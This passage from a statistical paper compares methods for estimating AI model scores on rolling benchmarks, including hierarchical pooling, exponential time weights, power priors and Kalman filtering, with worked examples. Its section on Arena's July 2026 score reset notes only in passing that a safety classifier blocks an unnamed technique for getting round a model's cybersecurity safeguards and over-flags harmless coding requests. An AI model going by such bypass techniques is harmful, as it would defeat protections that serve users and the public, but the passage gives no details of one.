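| 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 1.6 |
| 24 × 50 | 1,200 | 1.6 |
| 6 × unlimited | unlimited | 1.3 |

Quadrupling the number of windows reduces the error as much as having ten times as many items per window, with less than half the total number of items. Maintainers with a fixed budget can therefore estimate μ more precisely by spreading items over more windows, at least if each window costs little to set up. The gain is small when each window has few items, because most of the error is then sampling noise. Splitting the same 300 items into twelve windows of 25 would reduce the error only from 3.1 to 3.0 points.

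In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same formula with tasks in place of windows and repeated runs in place of items. The floor in their version is the error from the choice of tasks, which repeating runs, as SWE-rebench does, cannot remove.

When there are few groups and they differ a lot, the overall average stays uncertain however many items each group contains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of hierarchical models developed at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and includes a test of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Claude scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, each known to within about 3 points. Despite the more than 8,000 items, the interval for its overall performance was as wide as the range covered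 by both domains, because two domains are too few to estimate a general average precisely. Averaging all the items would have given about 78%, since most of them test reasoning, and the standard error would have been tiny.

Rolling benchmarks also have uneven groups, such as SWE-rebench's windows of 47, 57 and 110 tasks. A hierarchical estimate of μ weights each window by 1/(τ² + s²), which lies between weighting by size and weighting equally. When τ is 3.1 points, the 110-task window gets 1.9 times the weight of the 47-task window. When τ is 10 points, it gets only 1.2 times the weight, because the extra tasks then add little information about other months.

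### How little six windows reveal about τ

All these figures took τ as known, but the estimate of 3.1 points depends heavily on one or two answers. One more right answer in the latest window, 23 instead of 22, would have reduced it to 0.4 points, and two more would have reduced it to zero. A month earlier it would have been zero, because the first five windows differ by less than sampling noise alone would predict. So the evidence that windows differ comes from the latest one, whose score is in question.

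A 95% interval for τ supports the same conclusion. Under the normal model, the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, divided by τ² + s², follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. For the six scores, this gives an interval from 0 to about 17 points. As τ increases across that interval, the weight B rises from 0 to 0.86 and the estimate for the latest window falls from 57% to 46%. Two years of monthly windows with the same scatter would lower the upper limit to about 8 points, but the interval would still include zero.

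An estimate of zero is not enough reason to set τ to zero. If τ were 3.1 points, the method of moments would still return zero for about 47% of sets of six windows. Maximum-likelihood software often returns zero for the same reason. An analyst who accepted the zero would pool completely and report an uncertainty for μ that left out the variation between windows.

A fully Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of τ, but with so few windows the prior on τ strongly influences the result. Published defaults differ widely. For the spread between domains, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal distribution) with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 2.5 percentage points for a model that scores 57%. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), which presents a method for ending evaluations early, uses an exponential prior with a mean of 1 for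 the spread between items, or about 25 points for the same model. Neither prior was meant for windows, but an analyst could easily reuse either one. The table shows the results of applying both priors, and a half-normal prior of intermediate width, to the constructed data under the normal approximation.

| Treatment of τ | Average τ (points) | Average weight B | Latest window | Error for a new window's true score (points) |
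|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.09 | 55.8% ± 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Fixed at the moment estimate | 3.1 | 0.17 | 54.8% ± 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.27 | 53.5% ± 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Exponential prior, mean 1 | 5.6 | 0.34 | 52.6% ± 5.8 | 8.4 |

The estimate for the latest window moves by about 3 points, which is moderate compared with its error. The errors change more, and the uncertainty about a new window more than doubles between the narrowest and the widest prior. Under the intermediate prior, partial pooling makes the latest window's estimate as precise as one based on about 90 items, so fixing τ at 3.1 points overstated the gain. The mean μ is the least affected, since its estimate stays at 57% in every row and its error only rises from 3.0 to 4.1 points.

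Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking a prior by working out what data it implies. A τ of 1 on the log-odds scale would put 95% of monthly true scores between 16% and 90%, which is implausibly wide for a benchmark that draws its items from the same source every month. A τ of 0.3 gives a range of 42% to 70%, which seems about as wide as an analyst should expect without a specific reason to expect more variation. A prior on τ with a scale of 0.1 nearly rules out a τ above 5 points before any data arrive. The *HiBayES* data, with thousands of items per domain, could override such a prior, but six windows of 50 items can't. A flat prior on τ avoids the choice of scale, but it needs at least three windows to produce a proper posterior, and it gives even the largest values of τ as much weight as the plausible ones.

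In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a set of priors and report the resulting range of posteriors. For the latest window, the three priors in the table would give estimates from 52.6% to 55.8%. This approach is easy to apply and shows how much the prior matters, although the range depends on which priors are in the set. They also describe the priors in *HiBayES* as non-informative. Treating them that way would be a mistake with a handful of small windows, because the scale of 0.1 gives the latest score half the weight that the moment estimate gives it.

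Analysts have fitted such models to as few as five groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, compared novices who had access to a language model with novices who had only the internet, on five biology tasks. The analysis included models with independent effects for each task and models with partial pooling across the five. For the participant-level models, leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts a result it has not used, favoured partial pooling. That supports partial pooling for these five tasks, but predicting results on a sixth task, which is similar to predicting results in a new window, is much harder than predicting another participant's result on a known task.

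### The logistic model with crossed effects

A benchmark with many models and item-level results can support a fuller model. Write the log-odds that model m gets item i of window w right as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\mu+a_m-d_w-b_i+c_{mw}$$

$$d_w\sim\text{Normal}(0,\tau_d^2),\quad b_i\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma_b^2),\quad c_{mw}\sim\text{Normal}(0,\tau_c^2)$$

The terms a, d and b are the model's ability, the window's difficulty and the item's difficulty relative to its window. The last term, c, lets a model do unusually well or badly in one window for reasons that other models do not share. Without it, the formula is the Rasch model with the item difficulties grouped by window. Models and windows are crossed, meaning that several models are tested in each window and each model is tested in several windows. Each item belongs to only one window.

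A single model's log-odds vary between windows with variance τ_d² + τ_c², and the two terms can't be separated using that model's results alone. The shared difficulty d cancels in the difference between two models, so the variance of their average gap over K windows can't fall below 2τ_c²/K, which is low if the models' scores rise and fall together. Results from thirty models give a much better estimate of each window's difficulty than results from one, but they don't add windows, so τ_d is still estimated from six values.

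Getting a benchmark score from the logistic model requires averaging the chance of success over all items. Setting b to zero gives the chance of success on an item of average difficulty, which is a different quantity. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, a model with a 73% chance on an average item scores only about 65% overall. The difference matters for agent benchmarks, where many tasks are nearly certain successes or nearly certain failures.

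Evaluators already use parts of this model. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, using a free effect for each model, a free effect for each question and a random effect for each paper. It found no evidence that four of the models differed from the reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) fits a similar model to 5,940 attempts at 132 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks. It uses a random effect for each task and free effects for the model, the difficulty level and the scaffold, the software through which a model acts. Some of these fits failed the fitting software's strict convergence test, though the paper judges them close enough to use. Adding random effects for six windows would probably cause more convergence failures.

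*Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) gives an example of a time effect from outside AI evaluation, in a model of the UK Breeding Bird Survey. Counts belong to squares, squares belong to regions, and a year effect is crossed with both. The year effect can be separated from the square effects because the same squares appear in several years. Items in a rolling benchmark usually appear in only one window, so the windows have to be linked through the AI models tested in several of them.

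In practice, the table of models against windows has gaps. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a rolling benchmark of programming problems. Its results cover 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled, because older models were tested on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. The gaps depend on release dates, and newer models are generally stronger. Estimating each model's ability freely is therefore safer than assuming that all models come from one distribution.

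Shrinking the window effects also means correcting only partly for differences in difficulty when models skip windows. In the three-model example, window 6 was 14 points harder than window 5, and model C had skipped it. Full adjustment reduced C's lead over B from 12 points to 5. If shrinkage halved the estimated difference in difficulty to 7 points, C would keep a lead of 8.5. Free window effects are therefore probably better for ranking models that took different windows, provided each window has enough models to estimate its difficulty well. Random effects are more useful for sparse windows and for predicting new ones.

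### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

One of two further examples in the *HiBayES* paper compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, each with 257 to 3,498 items. The hierarchical model nested benchmarks within domains and domains within language models. On the coding benchmark DS-1000, the 95% interval was 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. Ordinary t-tests found the same differences, and the estimates hardly moved from the raw averages, as the shrinkage formula predicts for groups of this size. The model works on these data, but pooling should help more when groups are small.

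The other example used 165 GAIA tasks and 11,650 observations from four language models, some run at several levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. A binomial model fits such data poorly because it treats repeated attempts as independent, with the same chance of success. The beta-binomial model draws the success probability from a Beta distribution, and it predicted the data better.

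Luettgau and colleagues also propose comparing models by their intervals. Under their rules, two models differ if their intervals don't overlap, and they perform equally if the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. The second rule is unsafe for small windows. A model with 30 right answers out of 50 has an interval from 46% to 74%, and one with 600 right out of 1,000 has an interval from 57% to 63%. Under this rule, the two models would count as equal, although the first could be 10 points better or worse. Computing a posterior for the difference between the models avoids this problem.

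A later paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared simple confidence intervals, resampling of items, resampling of whole groups, and hierarchical models. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling groups. This stability is useful when runs are expensive, but it isn't enough to justify using hierarchical models, because a tight prior also makes estimates stable, whether or not they are right.

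Several groups have measured overdispersion in repeated runs, meaning variation beyond what the binomial model predicts for independent attempts. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, account for it by adding a single parameter κ to a hierarchical Rasch model. The extra parameter markedly improved the fit on both AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Rankings barely changed (the correlation was at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, also found overdispersion. Its beta-binomial Rasch model beat the binomial version by 155 units of expected log predictive density, a measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 21.4. Adding a discrimination parameter for each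 vulnerability did not help.

Overdispersion between attempts and the spread τ between windows are the same phenomenon at different levels, and ignoring either makes intervals too narrow. But a model of repeated attempts can't estimate τ. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit mixtures of Beta distributions to repeated attempts by a single AI system. With 30 AIME tasks and five attempts at each, their 95% intervals for measures of repeated success were 25 to 30 points wide, mainly because 30 tasks are a small sample. Intervals that also covered next year's competition would have to be wider.

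Related items create another kind of grouping. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by text similarity and gave all prompts in a cluster the same probability of success. They tested two small language models on four sets of attacks from the Garak security benchmark, with 25 runs of each combination. Their prediction errors were 4% to 73% lower than those of methods that ignored the clusters. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

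The correction changed some scores as well as their errors. On one set of attacks, a model's average success probability fell from 0.31 to about 0.26 because the new average weights all clusters equally, regardless of size. Equal weighting is partly a choice about what to estimate, and it makes sense if the clusters represent separate weaknesses. The method also pools completely within clusters and not at all between them, so its intervals have no term like τ²/K to account for clusters that happen to be missing from the benchmark.

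Clustering within windows also inflates the estimate of τ. If a window holds several near-copies of the same hard problem, its score will fall further than it would with 50 independent items, and the drop will look like variation between windows. If the smallest correction factor found by Llewellyn and colleagues, 1.3, applied to the constructed data, each window would hold the equivalent of 38 independent items, the sampling error would rise to 8.0 points, and the moment estimate of τ would be zero.

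None of these evaluation studies reports an effect for refresh windows. Luettgau and colleagues mention comparing runs separated in time as a possible use and suggest storing posteriors as priors for later evaluations, but their three examples contain no time effect. An analyst could define each window as a group in Pilditch's method, but the method estimates every group separately, so it would pool items within a window but not across windows. Adding a random window effect to these models would take little extra code, but there is still no evidence on how large τ is for language models on a real rolling benchmark.

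## Exponential time weights and the power prior

When the two-level hierarchical model estimates the latest window of the constructed data, it gives each of the five older windows the same weight, about 14%, whether the window is one month old or five. Exponential weighting makes older results count for less by multiplying the weight of every earlier window by a decay factor λ, between 0 and 1, each time a newer window arrives. This method doesn't require estimating τ, which is hard to do with only six windows, but the analyst has to choose λ.

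### The weighted score

Let a window's age be the number of newer windows, so that the latest window has age 0. Each item in a window then has weight λ^age. If window w has n_w items and the model gets k_w of them right, the weighted score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_w \lambda^{age_w}\,k_w}{\sum_w \lambda^{age_w}\,n_w}$$

The half-life h is the age at which an item's weight has fallen to one half. Setting λ^h = 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

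$$h=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda}$$

With λ = 0.7 the half-life is 1.9 windows. The table applies this value to the constructed data.

| Window | Age | Weight | Discounted right answers | Discounted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 5 | 0.168 | 5.21 | 8.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.240 | 6.72 | 12.01 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.343 | 11.32 | 17.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.490 | 13.23 | 24.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.700 | 21.00 | 35.00 |
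| 6 (latest) | 0 | 1.000 | 22.00 | 50.00 |
| Total | | | 79.48 | 147.06 |

The weighted score is 79.48/147.06, or 54.0%. Partial pooling gave 54.8% for the latest window, which is close because both methods put about a third of the weight on that window and the older scores are fairly similar.

The choice of λ matters more. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests repeating an analysis with several fixed discounts to see how much the result depends on them. The table below does this for the constructed data. Its last two columns show two different effective sample sizes, which are explained after the table.

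| λ | Half-life (windows) | Latest window's share of the weight | Weighted score | Discounted items | Sampling effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 44.0% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 51% | 51.4% | 98 | 145 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 34% | 54.0% | 147 | 224 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 21% | 56.2% | 234 | 291 |
| 1 | none | 17% | 57.0% | 300 | 300 |

The score rises by almost 5 points between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, which is more than its standard error at either value. The best λ depends on how fast the true score changes, and an analyst with a long enough record can tune it on held-out windows.

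### Old answers as fractions of new ones

Statisticians who work on clinical trials have a Bayesian version of this discount. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed building a prior from the data of a similar earlier study, D₀, and a number a₀ that expresses how uncertain those data are. The power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to the power a₀ and multiplies it by an initial prior π₀:

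$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0,a_0)\;\propto\; L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

A power of 0 discards the old data, and a power of 1 gives each old observation as much weight as a new one. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* restricts the power, a₀, to values from 0 to 1 because it generally makes no sense for old data to count more than current data. Smaller powers give the prior heavier tails, so new data can move the estimate more easily.

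With several old data sets, *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* multiplies their likelihoods together after raising each to the same power. Exponential weighting differs only in that each window has its own power, λ^age. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multipliers, so that the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

$$\ln \pi_0(\theta)+\sum_w \lambda^{age_w}\left[k_w\ln\theta+(n_w-k_w)\ln(1-\theta)\right]$$

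With a flat prior, setting the derivative to zero gives θ = S. The weighted score is therefore the peak of a power-prior posterior.

For right-or-wrong data, the power prior is as easy to use as an ordinary Beta prior. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the formula for one earlier study with x successes and y failures. An initial Beta(c, d) prior becomes Beta(a₀x + c, a₀y + d). With six windows, the analyst adds up the discounted counts:

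$$\text{Beta}\Big(1+\sum_w\lambda^{age_w}k_w,\;\;1+\sum_w\lambda^{age_w}(n_w-k_w)\Big)$$

With λ = 0.7, this is Beta(80.48, 68.58), with a mean of 54.0%, a standard deviation of 4.1 points and a 95% credible interval from 46% to 62%. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* notes that the posterior can be read as including a₀ × n₀ of the n₀ external patients. Read the same way, this posterior includes the 50 current answers and the equivalent of 97 of the 250 older ones.

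The total discount matters more here than how it is spread over the windows. A single power of 0.39 for all five older windows would also leave the equivalent of 97 old answers and would give an estimate of 54.3%. The two estimates would differ more if the older scores had a clear trend.

A posterior with a fixed power is also a compromise in a formal sense. It minimises a weighted sum of its Kullback-Leibler divergences from two other posteriors, one that ignores the old data and one that pools them completely. Kimura and Bondell (2025) restate this 2003 result in *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data*. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two posteriors. In the constructed data, these peak at 44% and 57%, and the compromise has a single peak at about 54%, a value that neither the latest window nor the full pool supports particularly well.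 Kimura and Bondell generalise the divergence so that the posterior can keep two peaks when old and new data conflict, but it is then usually no longer a Beta distribution.

### What a given λ assumes about drift

A discounted count can include a fraction of a correct item, such as 0.49, which no evaluator could observe. Discounting has a more concrete meaning under the normal approximation, where raising a likelihood to a power a multiplies its variance by 1/a. For a window with sampling variance s², this has the same effect as assuming that its true score also differed from today's by a random amount with variance s²(1/a − 1).

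For 50 items, s is about 7 points. At λ = 0.7, last month's window has a power of 0.7, which corresponds to an extra standard deviation of 4.6 points. The oldest window has a power of 0.168, which corresponds to 15.6 points. An analyst who chooses λ = 0.7 implicitly assumes that past and present scores differ by about these sizes, and that the differences are independent from window to window.

The same λ implies much less drift when windows are larger. With 500 items per window, s falls to 2.2 points and the implied difference for last month falls to 1.4 points, although a larger batch is no reason to expect a steadier model. The posterior would be based on 1,471 discounted items and have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. Maintainers who increase a benchmark's batch size should therefore reconsider λ, because the old value will probably make the results look more certain than they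 are.

### The two effective sample sizes

The weighted data have two effective sample sizes, and it is easy to report the wrong one. The weights sum to 147, so the posterior is based on the equivalent of 147 full-weight items. The sampling variance of the weighted score is the same as that of an unweighted score on about 224 items.

To derive the second number, treat the weights as fixed and give each answer the same variance σ². Multiplying an answer by w multiplies its variance by w², so the weighted mean has variance

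$$\text{Var}(S)=\frac{\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

where the sums run over items. An ordinary mean of n items has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{eff}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=50\times\frac{2.941^2}{1.934}\approx 224$$

The squared weights also appear in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Kimura and Tamano, 2026), which studies weighted averages of a current and a historical trial.

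| | Posterior | Sampling distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent items | 147 | 224 |
| Standard deviation or error (points) | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 95% interval | 46% to 62% | 48% to 61% |

The sampling interval is for the weighted average of the six true scores. If we redrew the items for all six windows many times and kept the same weights, the weighted score would vary around that average with a standard error of 3.3 points. Old answers are real observations for this purpose, and down-weighting them doesn't make them noisier.

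The credible interval is for a single score θ that is assumed to apply now. The power prior treats an old answer with weight w as a noisier measurement of θ, with variance σ²/w instead of σ². Substituting this variance into the formula above turns each w² in the numerator into w, which gives σ² divided by the sum of the weights. This interval is wider because it includes uncertainty about whether old answers still apply, while the other interval includes only the random variation in which items were drawn.

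If all six windows had the same true score, the credible interval would be too wide and would contain that score about 98% of the time. It would be too narrow in the earlier constructed case, where the true score is 60% in five windows and 50% in the sixth. The weighted score would average 56.6%, and the credible interval would contain today's 50% in about two thirds of repeated samples, compared with about half for the sampling interval. The credible interval, which is wider, is the better choice for today's score, but a 95% label on it would still be wrong after a drop of this size.

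Unequal weights reduce precision even when every vote or item is equally relevant. With λ = 0.7, 300 items give the same sampling precision as 224 equally weighted ones. In 2025 the voting site Arena (then called LMArena, and originally Chatbot Arena) started to weight comparisons between models inversely to how often they occur. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reported wider confidence intervals and more ties as a result. These weights were meant to balance the models and did not depend on the votes' age, but the same variance formula applies.

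### Age in months, windows or items

When windows are equal in size and regularly spaced, it doesn't matter whether age is measured in months, windows or items. The choice matters on SWE-rebench, where a 110-task batch covering March, April and part of May followed the 57-task window of February 2026. If an analyst had set λ = 0.7 for monthly windows of 50 items, the weight of a February task relative to a task in the new batch would depend on the unit.

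| Unit of age | Age of the February tasks | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 1 window | 0.70 |
| Calendar time | about 1.7 months between midpoints | 0.55 |
| Items | 110 newer items, or 2.2 standard windows | 0.46 |

Calendar time is the natural unit when evidence loses relevance as time passes, for instance because developers update an online service or items have had longer to leak. Counting windows makes more sense if changes come with each refresh, as when maintainers change the instructions or the source of the items. Counting items keeps the amount of retained data fairly steady, but it can discard good evidence. A batch of 500 items would reduce the previous window's weight to 0.03 even if it arrived only a week later.

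If no window arrives for three months, nothing changes when weights depend on the number of windows or items, but under calendar weighting every weight is multiplied by 0.7³, or 0.34. The weighted score stays at 54.0% and the sampling effective size at 224, because the factor cancels in both. However, the discounted count falls from 147 to 50, and the posterior standard deviation rises from 4.1 to 6.8 points. This growing uncertainty is an advantage of the Bayesian version for someone who wants today's score. The uncertainty would also grow for a model that the maintainers had stopped testing, whose score would otherwise keep the same error bar for years.

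When windows differ in size, the analyst must also choose whether to weight items or windows. The formula for S weights items. With age counted in windows, it gives the 110-task batch 73% of the total weight and the February window 27%. Averaging the two window scores with weights of 1 and 0.7 would give the batch 59%. A larger τ favours more equal weights across windows, as it does in the hierarchical estimate of μ.

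### Smooth decay and hard cutoffs

A hard cutoff gives full weight to the newest windows and none to the rest. Keeping the last four windows of the constructed data leaves 112 correct answers out of 200, or 56.0%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Both effective sample sizes are 200 because every remaining item has a weight of 1. A cutoff is easier to explain than a decay factor, and anyone can check which items it includes.

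The four-window cutoff and exponential weighting with λ = 0.7 have similar statistical performance when the true score changes steadily. The bias is proportional to the average age of the data, which is 1.5 windows for both methods. If the true score fell by 2 points per window, each method would overestimate today's score by about 3 points. The exponentially weighted score has a slightly smaller standard error, 3.3 points.

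The methods respond differently to a new window. Suppose the seventh window has 28 right out of 50, or 56%, the same as the cutoff estimate. Window 3, the best of all with 33 right, now drops out, so the cutoff estimate falls by 2.5 points to 53.5%. Exponential weighting avoids such jumps. It multiplies the running totals of right answers and items by 0.7 and then adds the new window, so a new window that matches the current score leaves it unchanged.

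A known break is the best reason for a cutoff. If a developer replaces the model behind a name, or maintainers rewrite the test instructions, all results before that date may be irrelevant and all results after it may be equally good evidence. Smooth decay then discounts the old results too slowly. On a long-running benchmark, the windows from before the change still hold λ^m of the total weight after m new windows. With λ = 0.7, that is 34% after three windows, and it takes nine windows to fall below 5%.

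### Arena's reset of Claude Fable 5

Arena made such a cut in July 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena updated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Code, Vision, Document and Search leaderboards on 12 July to reflect only votes from 1 July onward. The entry gives no reason for the change and doesn't mention the Text and Agent leaderboards, which also included Fable 5.

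The probable reason is that the service behind the name had changed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June, suspended it for all users on 12 June after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July. It returned with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks a technique for getting round the model's cybersecurity safeguards, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Arena (2026) announced Fable 5's return to the site on 1 July, the date it later chose as the cutoff.

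Outside tests suggest that the change affected results. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the restored model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work, about 10 points lower than in June. Its results on professional-services tasks were essentially unchanged. The drop in the coding score would justify resetting the Code leaderboard. It is a weaker explanation for the Vision and Document resets, and it doesn't explain why the Agent leaderboard was left out, since agents also do a lot of coding.

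Exponential weighting would have handled this badly because it weights votes by age, when what mattered was whether they came before the suspension. With a half-life of 30 days, a vote from 10 June would still have had almost half its original weight on 12 July. The cut probably reduced precision only slightly, because the public had been able to use the earlier version for only four days.

Arena's evaluation policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, has no general rule for reducing the weight of old votes or discarding them, but two of its rules come close. If a model collects votes anonymously before release, its score stays "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes after release. If a model released early on Arena differs from the version the developer later makes public, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate the public version. If the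 change in the service prompted the July reset, Arena applied similar reasoning there to a model that was already public.

There were alternatives to discarding the votes. In March 2026 Arena renamed an older version of an image model, grok-imagine-image, as a dated snapshot and gave the plain name to the latest version. The old votes remain as a record of the old version and can still help to rate its opponents. In the autumn, when Arena changed how it calculated two scores for agents, it promised to publish past results under the new definitions. Recalculation keeps all the old data at full weight, but it only works when the scoring method has changed and the model is still the same.

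A cutoff also works only if nothing important changes after the chosen date. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that any score taken with the classifiers on measures a "moving target", because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. Arena may therefore need more resets, and it can make them promptly only if developers announce such changes.

### Discounting by age alone

A fixed λ gives a window of a given age the same weight whether or not its results agree with the newest ones. If the older windows had all scored 44% like the latest, the posterior would have had a mean of about 44% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points. With their actual scores, the mean is 54% and the standard deviation is still 4.1 points. The disagreement between windows doesn't widen the posterior, even though its 95% interval now excludes the latest score.

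The fixed discount therefore discards useful data when nothing has changed, raising the standard error from 2.9 to 3.3 points, and keeps too much old data when something has. As in the earlier average of two groups, the bias is the old data's share of the weight times the gap in true scores. At λ = 0.7 the older windows hold 66% of the weight, so a 10-point drop in the latest window leaves a bias of 6.6 points. The total error for today's score is then 7.4 points, slightly more than the 7.1 points from the latest window alone. If the drop is only 3 points, the total error is 3.8 points, the same as under complete pooling and well below the 7.0 points from the latest window alone.

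No fixed weight above zero is safe against every possible gap. As Kimura and Tamano note, a trial cannot borrow at all if it must strictly limit false positives however different the old data are. They propose that the analyst state the largest tolerable gap in advance, then correct the test for the largest bias it could cause.

The same idea gives a cautious interval for a rolling benchmark. Suppose the older windows' true scores lie within 5 points of today's. The bias at λ = 0.7 is then at most 3.3 points. Extending the sampling interval by that amount on both sides gives 44% to 64%, which is narrower than the 30% to 58% from the latest window alone. If the assumed limit is raised from 5 points to more than about 11, the extended interval is wider than the latest window's, and borrowing at this rate no longer helps. A fixed λ does not adapt to the 15.6-point gap observed in the constructed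 data.

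## Sequential updating when ability or difficulty moves

An analyst who uses exponential weights has to choose λ, an abstract number. In sequential updating with a drift model, the analyst instead estimates something more concrete, how far the true score is likely to move between windows, and this estimate determines the weights. The method builds on the ordinary Bayesian update, which assumes the true score doesn't move.

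### Updating without drift

In the plain version, the posterior after each window becomes the prior for the next. From a flat Beta(1, 1), the six constructed windows lead one by one to Beta(172, 130), which is again the posterior from complete pooling, because

$$p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(y_1\mid\theta)\,p(y_2\mid\theta)\cdots p(y_t\mid\theta)$$

and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. If the bad sixth window had come first, the result would still be Beta(172, 130).

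An estimate can therefore change every month and still be out of date. With equal windows, window t moves the running average by only 1/t of the gap between the new score and the old average. After five years of monthly windows, a sudden and lasting drop of 10 points would lower the estimate by less than 0.2 points in its first month, while the standard error would have shrunk to a misleading 0.9 points. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, make the same objection to rating systems that treat a sports player's skill as fixed. In these systems, the uncertainty about a player's skill shrinks towards zero over a long career, even though real players change.

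### A random walk between windows

The simplest remedy lets the true score take a random step before each new window:

$$\theta_w=\theta_{w-1}+u_w,\quad u_w\sim\text{Normal}(0,q)\qquad\qquad y_w=\theta_w+e_w,\quad e_w\sim\text{Normal}(0,s^2)$$

Here s² is the sampling variance of one window, as before, and q is the drift variance, so a 2-point drift means that √q is 2 points. The steps average zero, so the model predicts no trend, but uncertainty grows over time. Variances of independent steps add, so a 2-point drift per month becomes a typical change of 4.9 points over six months and 6.9 over a year. Neighbouring windows are therefore more alike than distant ones, whereas the two-level hierarchical model treats every pair of windows as equally alike.

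### The Kalman filter

Kalman (1960) introduced the standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. Meinhold and Singpurwalla explain it to statisticians in *Understanding the Kalman Filter* as Bayes' theorem applied to each measurement in turn. The filter widens each posterior to allow for change before using it as the next prior.

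For a single score, each window requires two steps. The predict step comes before the new result. The estimate stays where it was, because the drift averages zero, but its variance V grows by the drift variance:

$$\hat\theta^-_w=\hat\theta_{w-1},\qquad V^-_w=V_{w-1}+q$$

The update step compares the new score with this prediction and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

$$g_w=\frac{V^-_w}{V^-_w+s^2},\qquad \hat\theta_w=\hat\theta^-_w+g_w\,(y_w-\hat\theta^-_w),\qquad V_w=(1-g_w)\,V^-_w$$

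The fraction g, called the gain, has the same form as the shrinkage weight B in the hierarchical model, with the variance of the prediction in place of τ². The gain is higher when the prediction is more uncertain or the window is larger.

The sixth window serves as an example, with a standard error of 7 points per window and a drift of 2 points. After five windows, the estimate is 59.4% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The predict step does not change the estimate but raises the standard deviation to 4.2 points. The gain is then 17.9/(17.9 + 49), or 0.27. The new score of 44% is 15.4 points below the prediction, so the estimate falls by 4.1 points to 55.3%, and its standard deviation falls to 3.6 points.

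### The steady-state gain

The gain is 0.52 at the second window, 0.38 at the third and 0.27 at the sixth. It keeps falling until each new window removes exactly as much variance as the drift adds. To find where it settles, note that the update step implies V = gs². The next prediction then has variance gs² + q. Rearranging the formula for the gain gives the same variance as gs²/(1 − g). Setting the two equal, dividing by s² and writing r for q/s² gives

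$$\frac{g}{1-g}=g+r\quad\Rightarrow\quad g^2=r(1-g)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g=\frac{-r+\sqrt{r^2+4r}}{2}$$

With a 7-point standard error and a 2-point drift, r is 4/49, or 0.082, and g is about 0.248. The standard deviation of the estimate settles at 7 × √0.248, or 3.5 points, and more history cannot reduce it. About 200 current items would give the same standard deviation.

Once the gain is constant, each estimate is g times the new score plus 1 − g times the previous estimate. Replacing the previous estimate by its own formula, again and again, gives

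$$\hat\theta_w=g\left[y_w+(1-g)\,y_{w-1}+(1-g)^2\,y_{w-2}+\dots\right]$$

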